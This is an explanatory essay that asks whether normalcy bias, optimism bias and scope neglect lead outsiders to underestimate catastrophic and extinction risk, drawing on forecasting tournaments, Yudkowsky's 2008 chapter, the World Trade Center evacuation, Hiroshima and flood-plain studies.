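# Normalcy bias, optimism bias and scope neglect: do outsiders underestimate catastrophe?

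## The claim that outsiders underestimate catastrophe, and what would show it

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk estimate how likely it is that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, a new technology or some natural event will kill a large share of humanity, or all of it. Human extinction has never happened, so these estimates rest on judgment, and people who work on these risks tend to give higher numbers than people who do not. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median skilled generalist at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a summary of the results by the tournament's organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute.

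A gap of that size can change a policy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers, converts the same forecasts into yearly risks. The specialists' figure for ordinary mortality is 18 times the generalists', but this barely affects the result because both figures are low. Their figure for extinction is 143 times higher, and the case for faster science may depend on which group is right. The author sides with the generalists but claims no expertise to judge the arguments independently.

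The self-selection argument is one explanation of the gap between specialists' and outsiders' estimates. Few people make a career of studying human extinction unless they already think it a live possibility, so a survey of the field would produce high estimates even if the research had taught its members nothing. Defenders of the specialists answer that outsiders err in the other direction. They argue that people read warning signs as ordinary events (normalcy bias), expect misfortune to fall on others (unrealistic optimism), and care about as much about a small loss as a vast one (scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect). On this account, the low estimates need correcting at least as much as the high ones.

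Both explanations could be true at once. A third possible explanation, which requires no bias, is that outsiders may give low numbers because they have not encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the arguments about AI safety worried least about catastrophe. But the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried sought out the arguments more often than others did.

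### Who counts as an outsider

A specialist is someone who works on or publishes about a catastrophic risk. Everyone else is an outsider, including members of the public and generalist forecasters. Technical skill alone does not make someone a specialist. Many of the experts in the 2025 survey were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to safety research, and those who had never worked on catastrophic risk would be outsiders.

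Superforecasters are generalists who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, on questions that resolve within about two years. They are outsiders too, but their better accuracy means that findings about students or householders do not automatically apply to them.

### Belief, value and action

A person who faces a danger forms a belief about its probability, places some value on avoiding the loss, and then acts or fails to act. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a precaution is worth taking when the cut in probability, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost. Lowering the chance of a $100,000 loss from 3% to 1%, for example, is worth up to $2,000. A mistake at any of these three steps can lead to a bad decision, but only a mistake about the probability explains a low forecast.

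The psychological case for the specialists goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), which cites a study showing that people can believe the right probability and still undervalue the risk. In different versions of a question, Carson and Mitchell told respondents that chlorinated drinking water caused either 0.004 or 2.43 deaths per 1,000 people each year. The second figure is about 600 times the first, but the amount respondents said they would pay to remove the risk rose only by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23. Household budgets explain part of the shortfall, since 600 times $3.78 is about $2,270. Still, a respondent who accepted the higher figure would have given a good forecast, because the researchers had supplied the probability, and could have put far too little value on the difference in deaths.

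People can fail to act on a danger even when they judge it correctly. In an experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke entered a room where subjects were sitting. Of the subjects who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three subjects sat together, someone reported it 38% of the time. When a subject sat with two confederates who ignored the smoke, the subject reported it only 10% of the time. Psychologists offer two mechanisms. Each person may leave the job to somebody else, which requires no error about the danger, or each may take the others' calm as a sign that there is no emergency, which is a change in belief. We can't tell from inaction alone which of the two happened.

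### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, so he counts as a specialist in the sense above. His draft of August 2006 already contains the main steps of the argument. He acknowledged that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, so he drew on general research on judgment, under ten headings. In his usage, existential risks include anything that could end the human species. The last column of the table below gives the likely effect on a judgment about extinction, which he does not always spell out.

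| Heading | Some of the borrowed evidence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Guesses about causes of death; householders who refuse cheap flood insurance | Belief: too high for hazards in the news, too low for hazards nobody remembers |
| Hindsight bias | 57% of participants who knew a flood had followed called a city negligent; 76% of those who did not know saw no need for precautions | Belief: past surprises look predictable, so future ones seem less likely |
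| Black swans | A hedge fund that lost over $500 million in one day in 1998 | Belief: too low for events outside the record |
| Conjunction fallacy | Analysts who rated an invasion plus a diplomatic break likelier than other analysts rated the break alone | Belief: too high for a detailed story, too low for "some cause or other" |
| Confirmation bias | Readers of arguments on gun control who attacked the side they disliked | Belief: whatever the person held before |
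| Anchoring | A wheel of fortune that shifted guesses about African membership of the United Nations | Belief: toward the first number in view |
| Affect heuristic | Good news about a technology's benefits that lowered its perceived risk | Belief: low for technologies people like, high for those they dislike |
| Scope neglect | Near-equal payments to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds | Value |
| Overconfidence | 98% confidence ranges that missed the truth 42.6% of the time | Belief: too extreme in either direction |
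| Bystander apathy | The smoke-filled room | Action |

Only hindsight bias and black swans consistently push probability estimates down. The chapter comes closest to the claim about outsiders in its discussion of availability, which can push estimates either way. In the 1978 study that Yudkowsky cites, people severely overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They ranked homicide above diabetes, and their errors tracked newspaper coverage closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 in two papers. Extinction is rare and often shown in films, so on that evidence people might overestimate its probability. Yudkowsky relied instead on flood studies, in which residents treated the floods they had experienced as the worst that could come. He suggested by analogy that people may tend to underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced one. A footnote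 reports Ćirković's observation that the Toba supereruption, around 73,000 BCE, may have come close to causing one, but it happened before writing and left no memory.

Other biases described in the chapter apply to specialists as much as anyone. Adding details to a story makes it less probable but can make it more convincing, so people who write scenarios of doom may overestimate how likely they are. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of striking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The chance of extinction from any cause is of this kind.

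Experts are overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would fail, giving ranges meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. Physicians who put the chance of pneumonia at 88% on average were right in fewer than 20% of cases, so they overestimated the harm they were looking for. People who gave odds of a million to one or more that an answer was correct were right only 90% of the time. That result should trouble an outsider who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million as much as a specialist who calls it nearly certain.

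Near the end, Yudkowsky says people sometimes ask him why, if a given existential risk is real, more people aren't doing something about it. His possible answers mix the three kinds of error. People may recall no past extinctions (belief), may get their moral satisfaction more easily elsewhere (value), or may be waiting to see whether anyone else acts (action). Later defenders of the specialists use the same list to explain low forecasts, although his question was about inaction and he also warned against diagnosing an opponent's psychology before refuting the opponent's facts.

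### Probabilities and odds

Comparing low forecasts takes a little arithmetic. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. People often call "1 in 100" odds, but it is a probability.

We can compare two forecasts by dividing one set of odds by the other. A forecaster at 10% has odds of 1/9 and a forecaster at 2% has odds of 1/49, so the ratio is 49/9, or about 5.4. The same difference in percentage points can correspond to very different odds ratios. An eight-point increase multiplies the odds by 1.4 when it goes from 50% to 58%, but by 9.8 when it goes from 1% to 9%.

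The ratio is also a convenient unit for the size of a bias. Suppose a habit of mind divides a person's odds by five. Someone whose evidence warrants 20% will then say a little under 5%, and someone whose evidence warrants 1% will say 0.2%. The bias is the same in both people, but the error is 15 percentage points in the first and less than one in the second. The scale matters because estimates of extinction risk vary so widely. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, discusses a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, and nearly all of that range would look like zero in percentage points.

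### What the claim needs

Psychological bias can explain outsiders' low forecasts only if it lowers the probabilities they state. A study of slow evacuation or stingy giving is relevant only when it also shows that the people involved thought the danger improbable. The direction of the bias also needs evidence. In *High impact low probability events*, a review of 109 papers, McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026) report that individuals either overestimate the frequency of such events or dismiss them entirely. They conclude that this bias, together with institutions' preference for short-term risks, produces systematic underestimation. For individuals, that follows only if the dismissers outweigh the overestimators, and an institution that spends its budget on nearer problems may have the probabilities right.

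The bias must also be present in the outsiders whose forecasts are in dispute. Much of the evidence in the 2008 chapter comes from students and householders, and none of it from people picked for their accuracy. Practice reduces the bias but may not remove it. In one experiment on confidence ranges, participants who received scores, feedback and an explanation of the problem cut the share of true answers that fell outside their ranges from 34% to 19%, still far above the correct rate of 2%. Superforecasters have had far more practice than that, and whether any bias remains in their long-range forecasts has to be measured. Their short-range record does not settle the question, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them and the specialists about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

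The hardest thing to show is that the bias carries over from familiar hazards to unprecedented ones. Researchers can say that people underrate floods and diseases because these have known frequencies, but extinction has none. Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to doubt that the bias carries over. He thought that catastrophes beyond the scale of recorded history, such as 500 million deaths, trigger a different mode of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child calmly discuss the end of the species. He called this an anecdotal observation. If he is right, the bias that affects how people think about floods may not affect how they think about extinction, and the different mode of thinking could lead them to either underestimate or overestimate the risk.

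The closest thing to a direct test is to compare how people judged a danger that was new to them with what happened. These comparisons mislead unless they include the feared disasters that never happened. Suppose forecasters give each of a hundred possible disasters a 1% chance, and one happens. Their forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but a historian who studied only that disaster would conclude that they had underestimated it.

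## The World Trade Center evacuation and slow responses to warnings

Evacuations are useful for studying normalcy bias because survivors can say when they noticed something was wrong and when they left. The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 produced some of the most detailed evidence of this kind. Hijackers flew an airliner into the north tower at 8:46 a.m. and another into the south tower sixteen minutes later. The south tower collapsed at 9:59 and the north tower at 10:28.

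Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) reconstructed the evacuation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*. They estimated that about 17,400 people were in the two towers when the first plane hit and that roughly 2,150 of them died.

### Whom the investigators interviewed

Nobody had a list of the people inside that morning, so the NIST investigators started from a list of badge holders, with more than 50,000 names for each tower. They drew 13,000 names per tower, searched for telephone numbers, and asked the people they reached whether they had been in the building. They left out floors 92 and above in the north tower, where nobody survived. This gave them 803 telephone interviews, 440 with survivors of the north tower and 363 with survivors of the south tower. They also held more than 225 longer interviews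 in person and six focus groups. To prepare the questions, they had analyzed 745 published accounts from 435 survivors.

The investigators completed telephone interviews with about half of the eligible survivors they reached. The overall response rate was lowest near the impact in the north tower, at 13% on floors 76 to 91, compared with 25% on the lowest floors. The investigators gave the upper floors more weight to compensate, but this doesn't correct for any differences between people who agreed to talk and people who didn't. The interviews also began about two years after the attack, so people were relying on memory for times measured in minutes.

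The investigators could interview only survivors, and this matters most for the top of the south tower, where people who were still there when the second plane hit had little chance of getting out. Survivors from floor 77 and above took 4.2 minutes on average to start leaving, compared with 6.3 minutes on the lower floors and 7.1 on the middle ones. The average at the top is probably shorter because people who took longer to leave were more likely to die. The problem is much smaller in the north tower. The investigators' estimates imply that only about 1.4% of the people who started below floor 92 there died, so the survivors' times describe nearly everyone in that group.

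### What people did before leaving

Half of the north-tower survivors below floor 77 had left their floor within three minutes of noticing that something was wrong, and half of those on floors 77 to 91 had left within five. The most commonly reported delay was one minute or less, but a quarter of the survivors from those upper floors took ten minutes or longer, and a few people took more than thirty. About nine in ten survivors of each tower had started to leave before the second plane hit. The median north-tower survivor descended 1.2 floors a minute, so someone who started on the 60th floor needed about 50 minutes to get down. For most people, the initial delay was a small part of the total evacuation time.

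| Survivors who reported this before leaving their floor | North tower | South tower |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to others | 70% | 75% |
| Gathered personal items | 46% | 57% |
| Helped others | 30% | 34% |
| Searched for others | 23% | 32% |
| Talked on the telephone | 16% | 16% |
| Continued working | 3% | 6% |
| Felt in danger themselves when first aware of the event | 41% | 29% |
| Felt in danger themselves later, before leaving | 52% | 42% |

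If normalcy bias means carrying on as though nothing had happened, the clearest cases are the few people who kept working. One survivor on a floor in the 60s of the north tower went back to a fax machine because some documents had not gone through. Documentaries about the building had made this person feel safe. Most of the other activities in the table look like attempts to understand the event, prepare to leave or look after colleagues.

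Disaster researchers call the first of these activities milling. People who receive an unclear warning look for confirmation before they act, mostly by talking to others and watching what they do. In the north tower, 28% of survivors said they had actively looked for information, compared with 18% in the south tower. Most wanted to know what had happened, and far fewer wanted instructions. Around four in ten never found what they were looking for. One north-tower worker, somewhere between the 70th and 79th floors, searched the internet, phoned a mother who had a television, then phoned a brother-in-law, and left only after seeing the plane hit the other tower.

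### Which factors predicted delay

Averill and colleagues used regression to separate the causes of delay. Their main equation was linear. Leaving out the constant and the error term, it had this form:

delay = b₁ × cues + b₂ × floor + b₃ × information received + b₄ × perceived risk + b₅ × information sought + b₆ × preparations

Cues are physical signs such as smoke, debris or a shaking building. Preparations are anything people did before leaving, such as making phone calls or packing a bag. Each coefficient b gives the direct effect of one factor when the others stay the same. Three more equations predicted the preparations, the information people sought, and the risk they perceived. With these, the investigators could trace indirect effects, where one factor changes a second, which then changes the delay. The equation for delay accounted for 49% of the variation in the north tower and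 56% in the south, which is high for a study of human behavior.

Preparations were the strongest predictor of when people left. Physical cues and a high starting floor made people seek information, and those who sought information made more preparations and so left later. With the other factors equal, however, people on higher floors left sooner.

Perceived risk had no direct effect on delay in either tower. This is evidence against the simplest account of normalcy bias, in which people stay mainly because they don't believe they are in danger. In the south tower, the only effect of perceived risk was an indirect link to later departure. People who felt more at risk sought more information and made more preparations, and both were associated with leaving later. This evidence is limited because survivors reported their feelings of danger in hindsight and the investigators chose the causal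 order of the factors in advance.

### From warning to action

Researchers who study public warnings often describe the response as a series of steps. A person has to hear the warning, understand it, believe it, decide it applies to them and then act on it. Between steps, people check with one another, which is called milling. A warning can fail at any step, and only some of these failures come from misjudging the danger.

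Staff in the north tower lobby repeatedly ordered an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but the crash had damaged the communications equipment and the people upstairs did not hear them. Fewer than 1% of survivors from that tower said that they left because of a fire alarm. People in the south tower did hear announcements, but at about 9:00 a.m. staff told them that there was a fire in the north tower, that the south tower was secure and that they should return to their offices. Some took this as an order and others as a suggestion. Two minutes later, about a minute before the plane hit the south tower, staff announced that people could begin to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it.

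When people in the south tower first became aware of the event, 52% thought that others were in danger and 29% thought that they themselves were. The difference was reasonable at that point, since the fire was in the other building.

People can also take a precaution because others are taking it, without first raising their own estimate of the risk. Only 42% of south-tower survivors had felt in danger themselves by the time they left, yet about nine in ten had set off before a plane hit their building. One worker on a floor in the 80s went straight to the stairs when a colleague shouted that there was a bomb, and told the interviewer, "I didn't think I was in danger at this point." When asked for a single reason for leaving, 21% of south-tower survivors said that somebody had told them to go and 11% said that friends or co-workers were going.

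A sense of duty could delay people who had already started to leave. A fire warden from a floor in the 50s of the south tower walked down a few flights, remembered the job and took an elevator back up to check for others. The warden was still there, on the phone, when the plane hit, and then left at once.

### Awareness without evacuation in Hiroshima

Most people in the towers left within minutes. In Japan's Hiroshima Prefecture, only 0.74% of people evacuated when heavy rains came in 2018, even though the prefecture had run a large disaster education program after a landslide killed 75 people in 2014. *Can nudges save lives?* (Ohtake, 2021) reports that the share of residents who had checked shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018.

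The fall from 57.2% to 0.74% may be weaker evidence of normalcy bias than it looks. If the second figure is a share of all residents, it includes people whose homes faced no threat from a flood or landslide. Staying may also have been sensible for people who did face some danger. Suppose someone would pay $100 to avoid a night in a shelter and $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. That person should leave only if staying carries a risk of death greater than 1 in 100,000. The risk could be well above that in a house below an unstable slope and far below it in a house on high ground.

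Ohtake acknowledges that some residents may have decided rationally to stay, and that others may have thought they should leave but failed to. He offers three explanations from behavioral economics, none of which requires people to underestimate the chance of a landslide. Present bias leads people to put off leaving once an advisory arrives, even though they had intended to go. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Diminishing sensitivity makes a small, certain loss, such as a night in a shelter, feel worse than a gamble on a large one.

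He and his colleagues also tested messages on Hiroshima residents in a randomized survey. In two of the messages, they told residents that most people who had evacuated in the past did so because others around them were leaving, so a person's own choice could save or endanger others. Both messages led more people to say they would evacuate in a hypothetical flood than the prefecture's usual message did, though neither included information about how likely a disaster was. These were only stated intentions, and the 2018 rains had already shown that people may not act on their intentions and preparation. Still, the result suggests that the decision to leave depends on more than the probability of a disaster.

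### The claim that 70% or 80% of people show normalcy bias

Popular accounts often say that 70% or 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster, but the origin of this figure is unclear. An early version of Wikipedia's *Normalcy bias*, with references up to April 2014, gives no percentage. It defines normalcy bias as a mental state that people enter when facing a disaster, which causes them to underestimate both its likelihood and its effects. It suggests that this happens because stress slows the brain, which may then settle on a default response such as paralysis.

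Misjudging a danger is different from freezing, so a percentage means little unless it is clear which one it measures. Misjudgment is hard to measure because a researcher would need to know how likely people thought they were to die and how likely they should have thought it. Survivors' answers can't supply either. In the north tower, 41% felt in danger at first, while about 1.4% of the people below floor 92 died. These figures don't show that people overestimated the risk, since even a 5% chance of death is a danger, and many people lived because they left.

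In interviews, 70% of north-tower survivors and 75% of south-tower survivors of the World Trade Center attack said they talked to others before leaving, which is close to the 70% or 80% figure given for the bias. But talking to colleagues is how people in an office find out whether there is an emergency, so it would be a mistake to count all of these survivors as biased. Without a study that defines and measures the bias, the 70% or 80% figure is not evidence that outsiders underestimate catastrophe.

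### The view from disaster sociology

Many sociologists who study disasters think a slow response is often reasonable when the signs are unclear. They also think officials misjudge the public by expecting panic, which rarely occurs.

Workers in the towers had some good reasons to hesitate before leaving. In August 1977 a caller threatened to bomb the World Trade Center, and about 35,000 people left the two towers, which reopened the same afternoon. Many had been reluctant to go because employers had docked their pay for leaving during earlier incidents. Leaving could also be dangerous. On 11 September debris from the north tower was falling on the streets and plaza, and a piece of metal struck the arm of a south-tower worker who reached the street just as the second plane hit. A person in the south tower at 8:55 had good reason to think that the emergency was confined to the north tower.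 The decision to stay looks foolish to us because we know that a second plane was coming, and a study of this one morning leaves out all the alarms after which people who stayed were right.

Delay is harder to defend when the signs of danger were strong. Averill and colleagues found that physical cues, such as smoke or fallen ceilings, increased delay both directly and through information-seeking. If people were simply waiting for better evidence, those who saw these cues should have left sooner than those who saw nothing. Some of the delay has an innocent explanation, since debris trapped people near the impact and others stayed to help injured colleagues. The regression can't show how much delay remains without those cases, so normalcy bias may account for part of it.

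A large literature supports the argument about panic. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) reviews research on how false beliefs about the public affect police, firefighters and other responders. It defines a disaster myth as a belief about human behavior in disasters that research has refuted. Common examples are that people panic, loot, or become too stunned to function. The belief that people are too stunned to function is close to the paralysis in popular descriptions of normalcy bias. An Israeli study cited in the review found that police, firefighters and ambulance crews believed some myths more strongly than ordinary people did.

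According to Tavori and colleagues, officials who expect panic tend to centralize control, send personnel to keep order instead of rescuing people, and withhold information. After the radiation leak at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread, saying they might cause panic. It apologized in May. Residents who stayed in the path of the radiation because they had no forecast lacked information that the government already had, so they were not showing normalcy bias.

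The review is better evidence for what researchers in this field think than for how officials behave. It covers 21 sources, of which 14 discuss panic and 13 are theoretical or conceptual papers. Only one tested whether people who believed the myths preferred different ways of handling an emergency, and none tested whether responders who had stopped believing them made different decisions in the field. The review's search was limited to work that already treated these beliefs as myths, so it can't show how often panic occurs. The World Trade Center interviews mostly fit the sociologists' view, since about a third of survivors in each tower helped others before leaving. However, some in the north tower said they left because people were panicking.

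### What delay says about estimates of distant risks

A person deciding whether to leave a burning building has minutes to choose and must give something up to act, even if it is only an unfinished task or a day's pay, while a person who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% can take weeks over the question and loses nothing by writing a higher number. Most of the explanations for delay in the towers and in Hiroshima involve factors like present bias, a duty to check the floor or the discomfort of a shelter, which can slow an evacuation but have no obvious effect on a forecast.

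The two situations are more alike in how people interpret evidence. Someone who hears a specialist warn about an engineered pandemic may do what people in the towers did and look at how others are reacting. In an office this is sensible, because a colleague may have a better view from the window or have spoken to security. It works less well for extinction, because most of the people an outsider could consult have not looked into the question either, so their calm is weak evidence of safety. The habit could therefore lower outsiders' estimates without good reason. But specialists could just as naturally look to other specialists, whose alarm is no more independent than the outsiders' calm.

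The evacuation studies also can't show how large such an effect is. Correcting a forecast for normalcy bias requires knowing how far the bias shifts a person's odds, and a five-minute delay can't be converted into an odds ratio. The investigators asked survivors whether they had felt in danger, but not how likely they had thought they were to die. Another part of the popular definition is closer to forecasting because it concerns a belief about probability. According to the Wikipedia entry, people with a normalcy bias assume that a disaster that has never happened never will. Researchers can test this by asking people who live with a known hazard how likely they think it is, for example by asking people near a flood-prone river about the chance of a flood.

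## Flood-plain residents and disasters nobody remembers

Robert Kates, a geographer at the University of Chicago, asked people on flood plains this kind of question for a dissertation he published in 1962. His main site was LaFollette, Tennessee, a town where Big Creek had flooded badly in 1950. He gave householders and business owners there a 16-page questionnaire and compared the town with five others in Indiana, Wisconsin, New York and California.

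Kates's best-known finding is that recent floods "appear to set an upward bound to the size of loss" that residents thought worth worrying about (quoted in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980). Someone whose worst flood had reached the front step would plan for water no higher than that. Kates blamed an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred."

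The residents did not generally deny that floods would come. Most of those Kates questioned in LaFollette saw the 1950 flood as one of a series, although some thought that dredging the creek had removed the danger. But they did not take into account a flood larger than the ones they knew. This finding bears on extinction, which would be larger than any disaster on record. However, people don't always worry about everything they believe could happen. A shopkeeper might accept that a much larger flood is possible and still not prepare for it, because no number of sandbags would help.

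Concern also faded. Some business owners told Kates's interviewers that they had stocked sandbags right after the flood, later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and were no longer sure where they were. Travis retells this story in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates* and points out that Kates also criticized the experts. One engineering calculation put the flood to expect once in 1,000 years on Big Creek at about one and a half times the size of another source's "maximum probable flood," so the two figures can't both be right. Kates thought that engineers often presented guesses as facts and tended to play safe and overbuild. The residents may therefore have failed to consider the largest floods, and the engineers may have exaggerated them.

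### Levees and the building behind them

Flood defenses can make the residents' mistake more expensive. A dam or levee stops the small floods that people would otherwise see every few years, so the land seems safe and people build on it. A flood too big for the defenses then destroys far more than it would have before. Yudkowsky cites 1978 work on this "levee effect" by Burton and colleagues, who reported that it raises average yearly damage.

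Suppose a town has a 10% chance each year of a small flood costing $1 million and a 1% chance of a large one costing $5 million. Its average yearly loss is 0.10 × $1 million + 0.01 × $5 million, or $150,000. A levee that stops the small floods should cut this to $50,000. But if new building behind the levee raises the cost of the large flood to $20 million, the average loss becomes $200,000.

American flood losses did keep rising as the government built defenses. Gilbert White, who had taught Kates, led a study of the 21 years after 1936, during which the government spent $4 billion on flood protection. His group found that yearly losses kept growing at about the same rate, according to Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks*. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* that by the 1970s spending had passed $10 billion and losses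 were still rising. They gave the example of Hurricane Agnes, which caused more than $3 billion of flood damage in Pennsylvania in 1972 even though the area had about 66 dams.

National totals are weak evidence about anyone's beliefs. Kates thought better damage records and a temporary increase in flooding might explain part of the rise. People may also judge the risk accurately and still build behind a levee because the site is worth more to them than an occasional flood costs. They didn't always bear that cost themselves, since federal relief left many victims better off than before the disaster.

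The same problem affects the evidence from insurance. Few people could have bought flood cover when Kates did his research, and the agents in LaFollette didn't know its terms. SEWRPC's *Flood Insurance Terms Announced* (1969), a newsletter article from a Wisconsin planning commission, dates the start of the federally subsidized program to January 1969. In the 1970s Slovic and colleagues reported that people would not voluntarily buy insurance even at heavily subsidized rates, and that nobody knew why.

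Suppose a subsidized policy costs $100 a year and pays $20,000 after a flood. It is a bargain for anyone who thinks the yearly chance of such a flood is above 0.5%. A resident who turns it down may think the chance is lower, but may also be short of cash or expect the government to pay.

Some residents also judge their risk fairly well. *Flood Risk Perception in the Red River Basin, Manitoba*, a thesis comparing residents with flood-management officials, found that many residents were generally aware of the objective risk, although past floods and large flood defenses influenced their views. The officials' views also involved some value judgments, and the thesis linked the gap between the two groups to poor communication.

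### The availability heuristic

Psychologists often explain Kates's finding by the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily one can think of examples. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the reverse, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park."

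The shortcut works when the examples that come to mind are a fair sample of what happens. A resident who has seen three shallow floods can easily imagine a fourth, but has no memory to draw on when imagining a deep one. Yudkowsky's analogy between floods and extinction depends on this difficulty.

Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment on how people judge causes that nobody has mentioned. Students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated what percentage of failures each would cause. The full diagram had six named causes and a category for all other problems, and students who saw it put 7.8% of failures in the "other" category. Some students saw a diagram with three of the named causes missing. They should have put 46.8% in "other" to cover the missing causes, but their estimate was only double that of the first group. In a second study, people who saw a shortened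 diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

This suggests one way outsiders could underestimate the risk of extinction. A person who can name only nuclear war and asteroids may allow too little for everything else. Specialists can name more causes, and so could reach a higher total without exaggerating any of them. But professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly on the diagram as the students, so specialists may also allow too little for causes they haven't thought of.

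Availability can also raise estimates. Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade. Heavy newspaper coverage may likewise explain why people overestimated homicide in the study of causes of death that Yudkowsky cites.

Slovic and colleagues concluded that discussing an unlikely hazard can raise its perceived risk, whatever the evidence shows. Their example was research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources. In the 1970s, biologists publicly raised the possibility that newly created organisms could escape from the laboratories doing this work. Later scenarios were more frightening, and the scariest got the most publicity, although the dangers were still hypothetical. Specialists in extinction discuss it for a living, so this effect should be stronger in them than in anyone else.

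### Learning a risk from a description or from experience

Whether people give a rare event too much or too little weight depends partly on how they learned about it. Researchers who study risky choices have usually told people the odds. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people then act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. In a 2004 experiment, *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues reported that people who had to discover the odds for themselves did the opposite.

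One hundred students at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, took part. Half read a description of two options that included all the probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome from a hidden set. They could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing one button to play for real money. Each student worked on three of the six problems in the table below, so each percentage comes from 25 students. A point was worth two cents.

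| Option with the higher average | Alternative | Chose the higher average after reading the odds | Chose the higher average after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Losing 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Losing 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
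| 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Every difference was in the direction expected if the students who sampled gave the rare outcome less weight. Only the difference on the second problem was small enough to be due to chance.

The third problem most resembles a decision about disaster, since accepting a certain loss of 3 points is like buying protection against a loss of 32. Of the students who knew the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. The gamble lost 3.2 points on average, so choosing it over the certain loss of 3 was only a small mistake.

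The students who sampled clicked a median of 15 times per problem across both buttons. With so few draws, most people see a rare outcome less often than its true frequency would suggest, and 78% of the students did. On the third problem, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Later draws also predicted choices better, with average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicting 75% of choices and those in the first half predicting 59%. Rare outcomes are less likely than common ones to have turned up recently.

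Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error caused the difference, so no new theory of how people treat rare events was needed. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. If Fox and Hadar are right, the students reasoned normally from unrepresentative evidence, and a better sample would correct them. But researchers infer how much weight people give an event from their choices, not from the probabilities they state. So if people also underweight events whose frequency they know, the error may lie in how they choose, and that kind of error wouldn't make a forecast too low.

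Someone who reads a specialist's estimate of extinction risk is learning from a description, and laboratory evidence suggests that people who learn this way give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions. But the same person has also lived through decades without a global catastrophe, and that experience could have the opposite effect. Hertwig and colleagues studied the two kinds of learning separately, so their experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

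### How often people see nothing

Flood-plain residents can have a similarly small sample over a much longer time. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Even over 70 years, the chance is nearly half.

Suppose every resident estimates the yearly chance by dividing the number of floods they have seen by 20. About 81.8% will answer zero, 16.5% will answer 5%, and 1.7% will answer 10% or more. The average answer is correct, at 1%, but the median is zero. A survey that reported the median would make the residents look complacent, although they all used the same reasonable method. In practice, a flood hits a whole town at once, so neighbors can't correct one another by comparing memories, and most towns would have no one who remembered a flood.

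This would also produce the mixture of overestimation and dismissal that McMillan and colleagues described in their review of high-impact, low-probability events. They say such events typically have no recent precedent, although an older or more distant event may have been similar, or familiar hazards may combine in a new way. They warn that the historical frequency of these events is an unreliable guide. However, they cite only one source for their claim that individuals misjudge the odds, and their contributors chose many of the papers by expert judgment rather than a fixed rule.

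### Near misses and false alarms

Experience can mislead people even when the danger did appear. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments that near misses, in which people could have come to harm but escaped, lowered the risk people perceived. Slovic and colleagues had described a similar process in bad drivers, who make trip after trip without an accident, each of which seems to confirm their skill.

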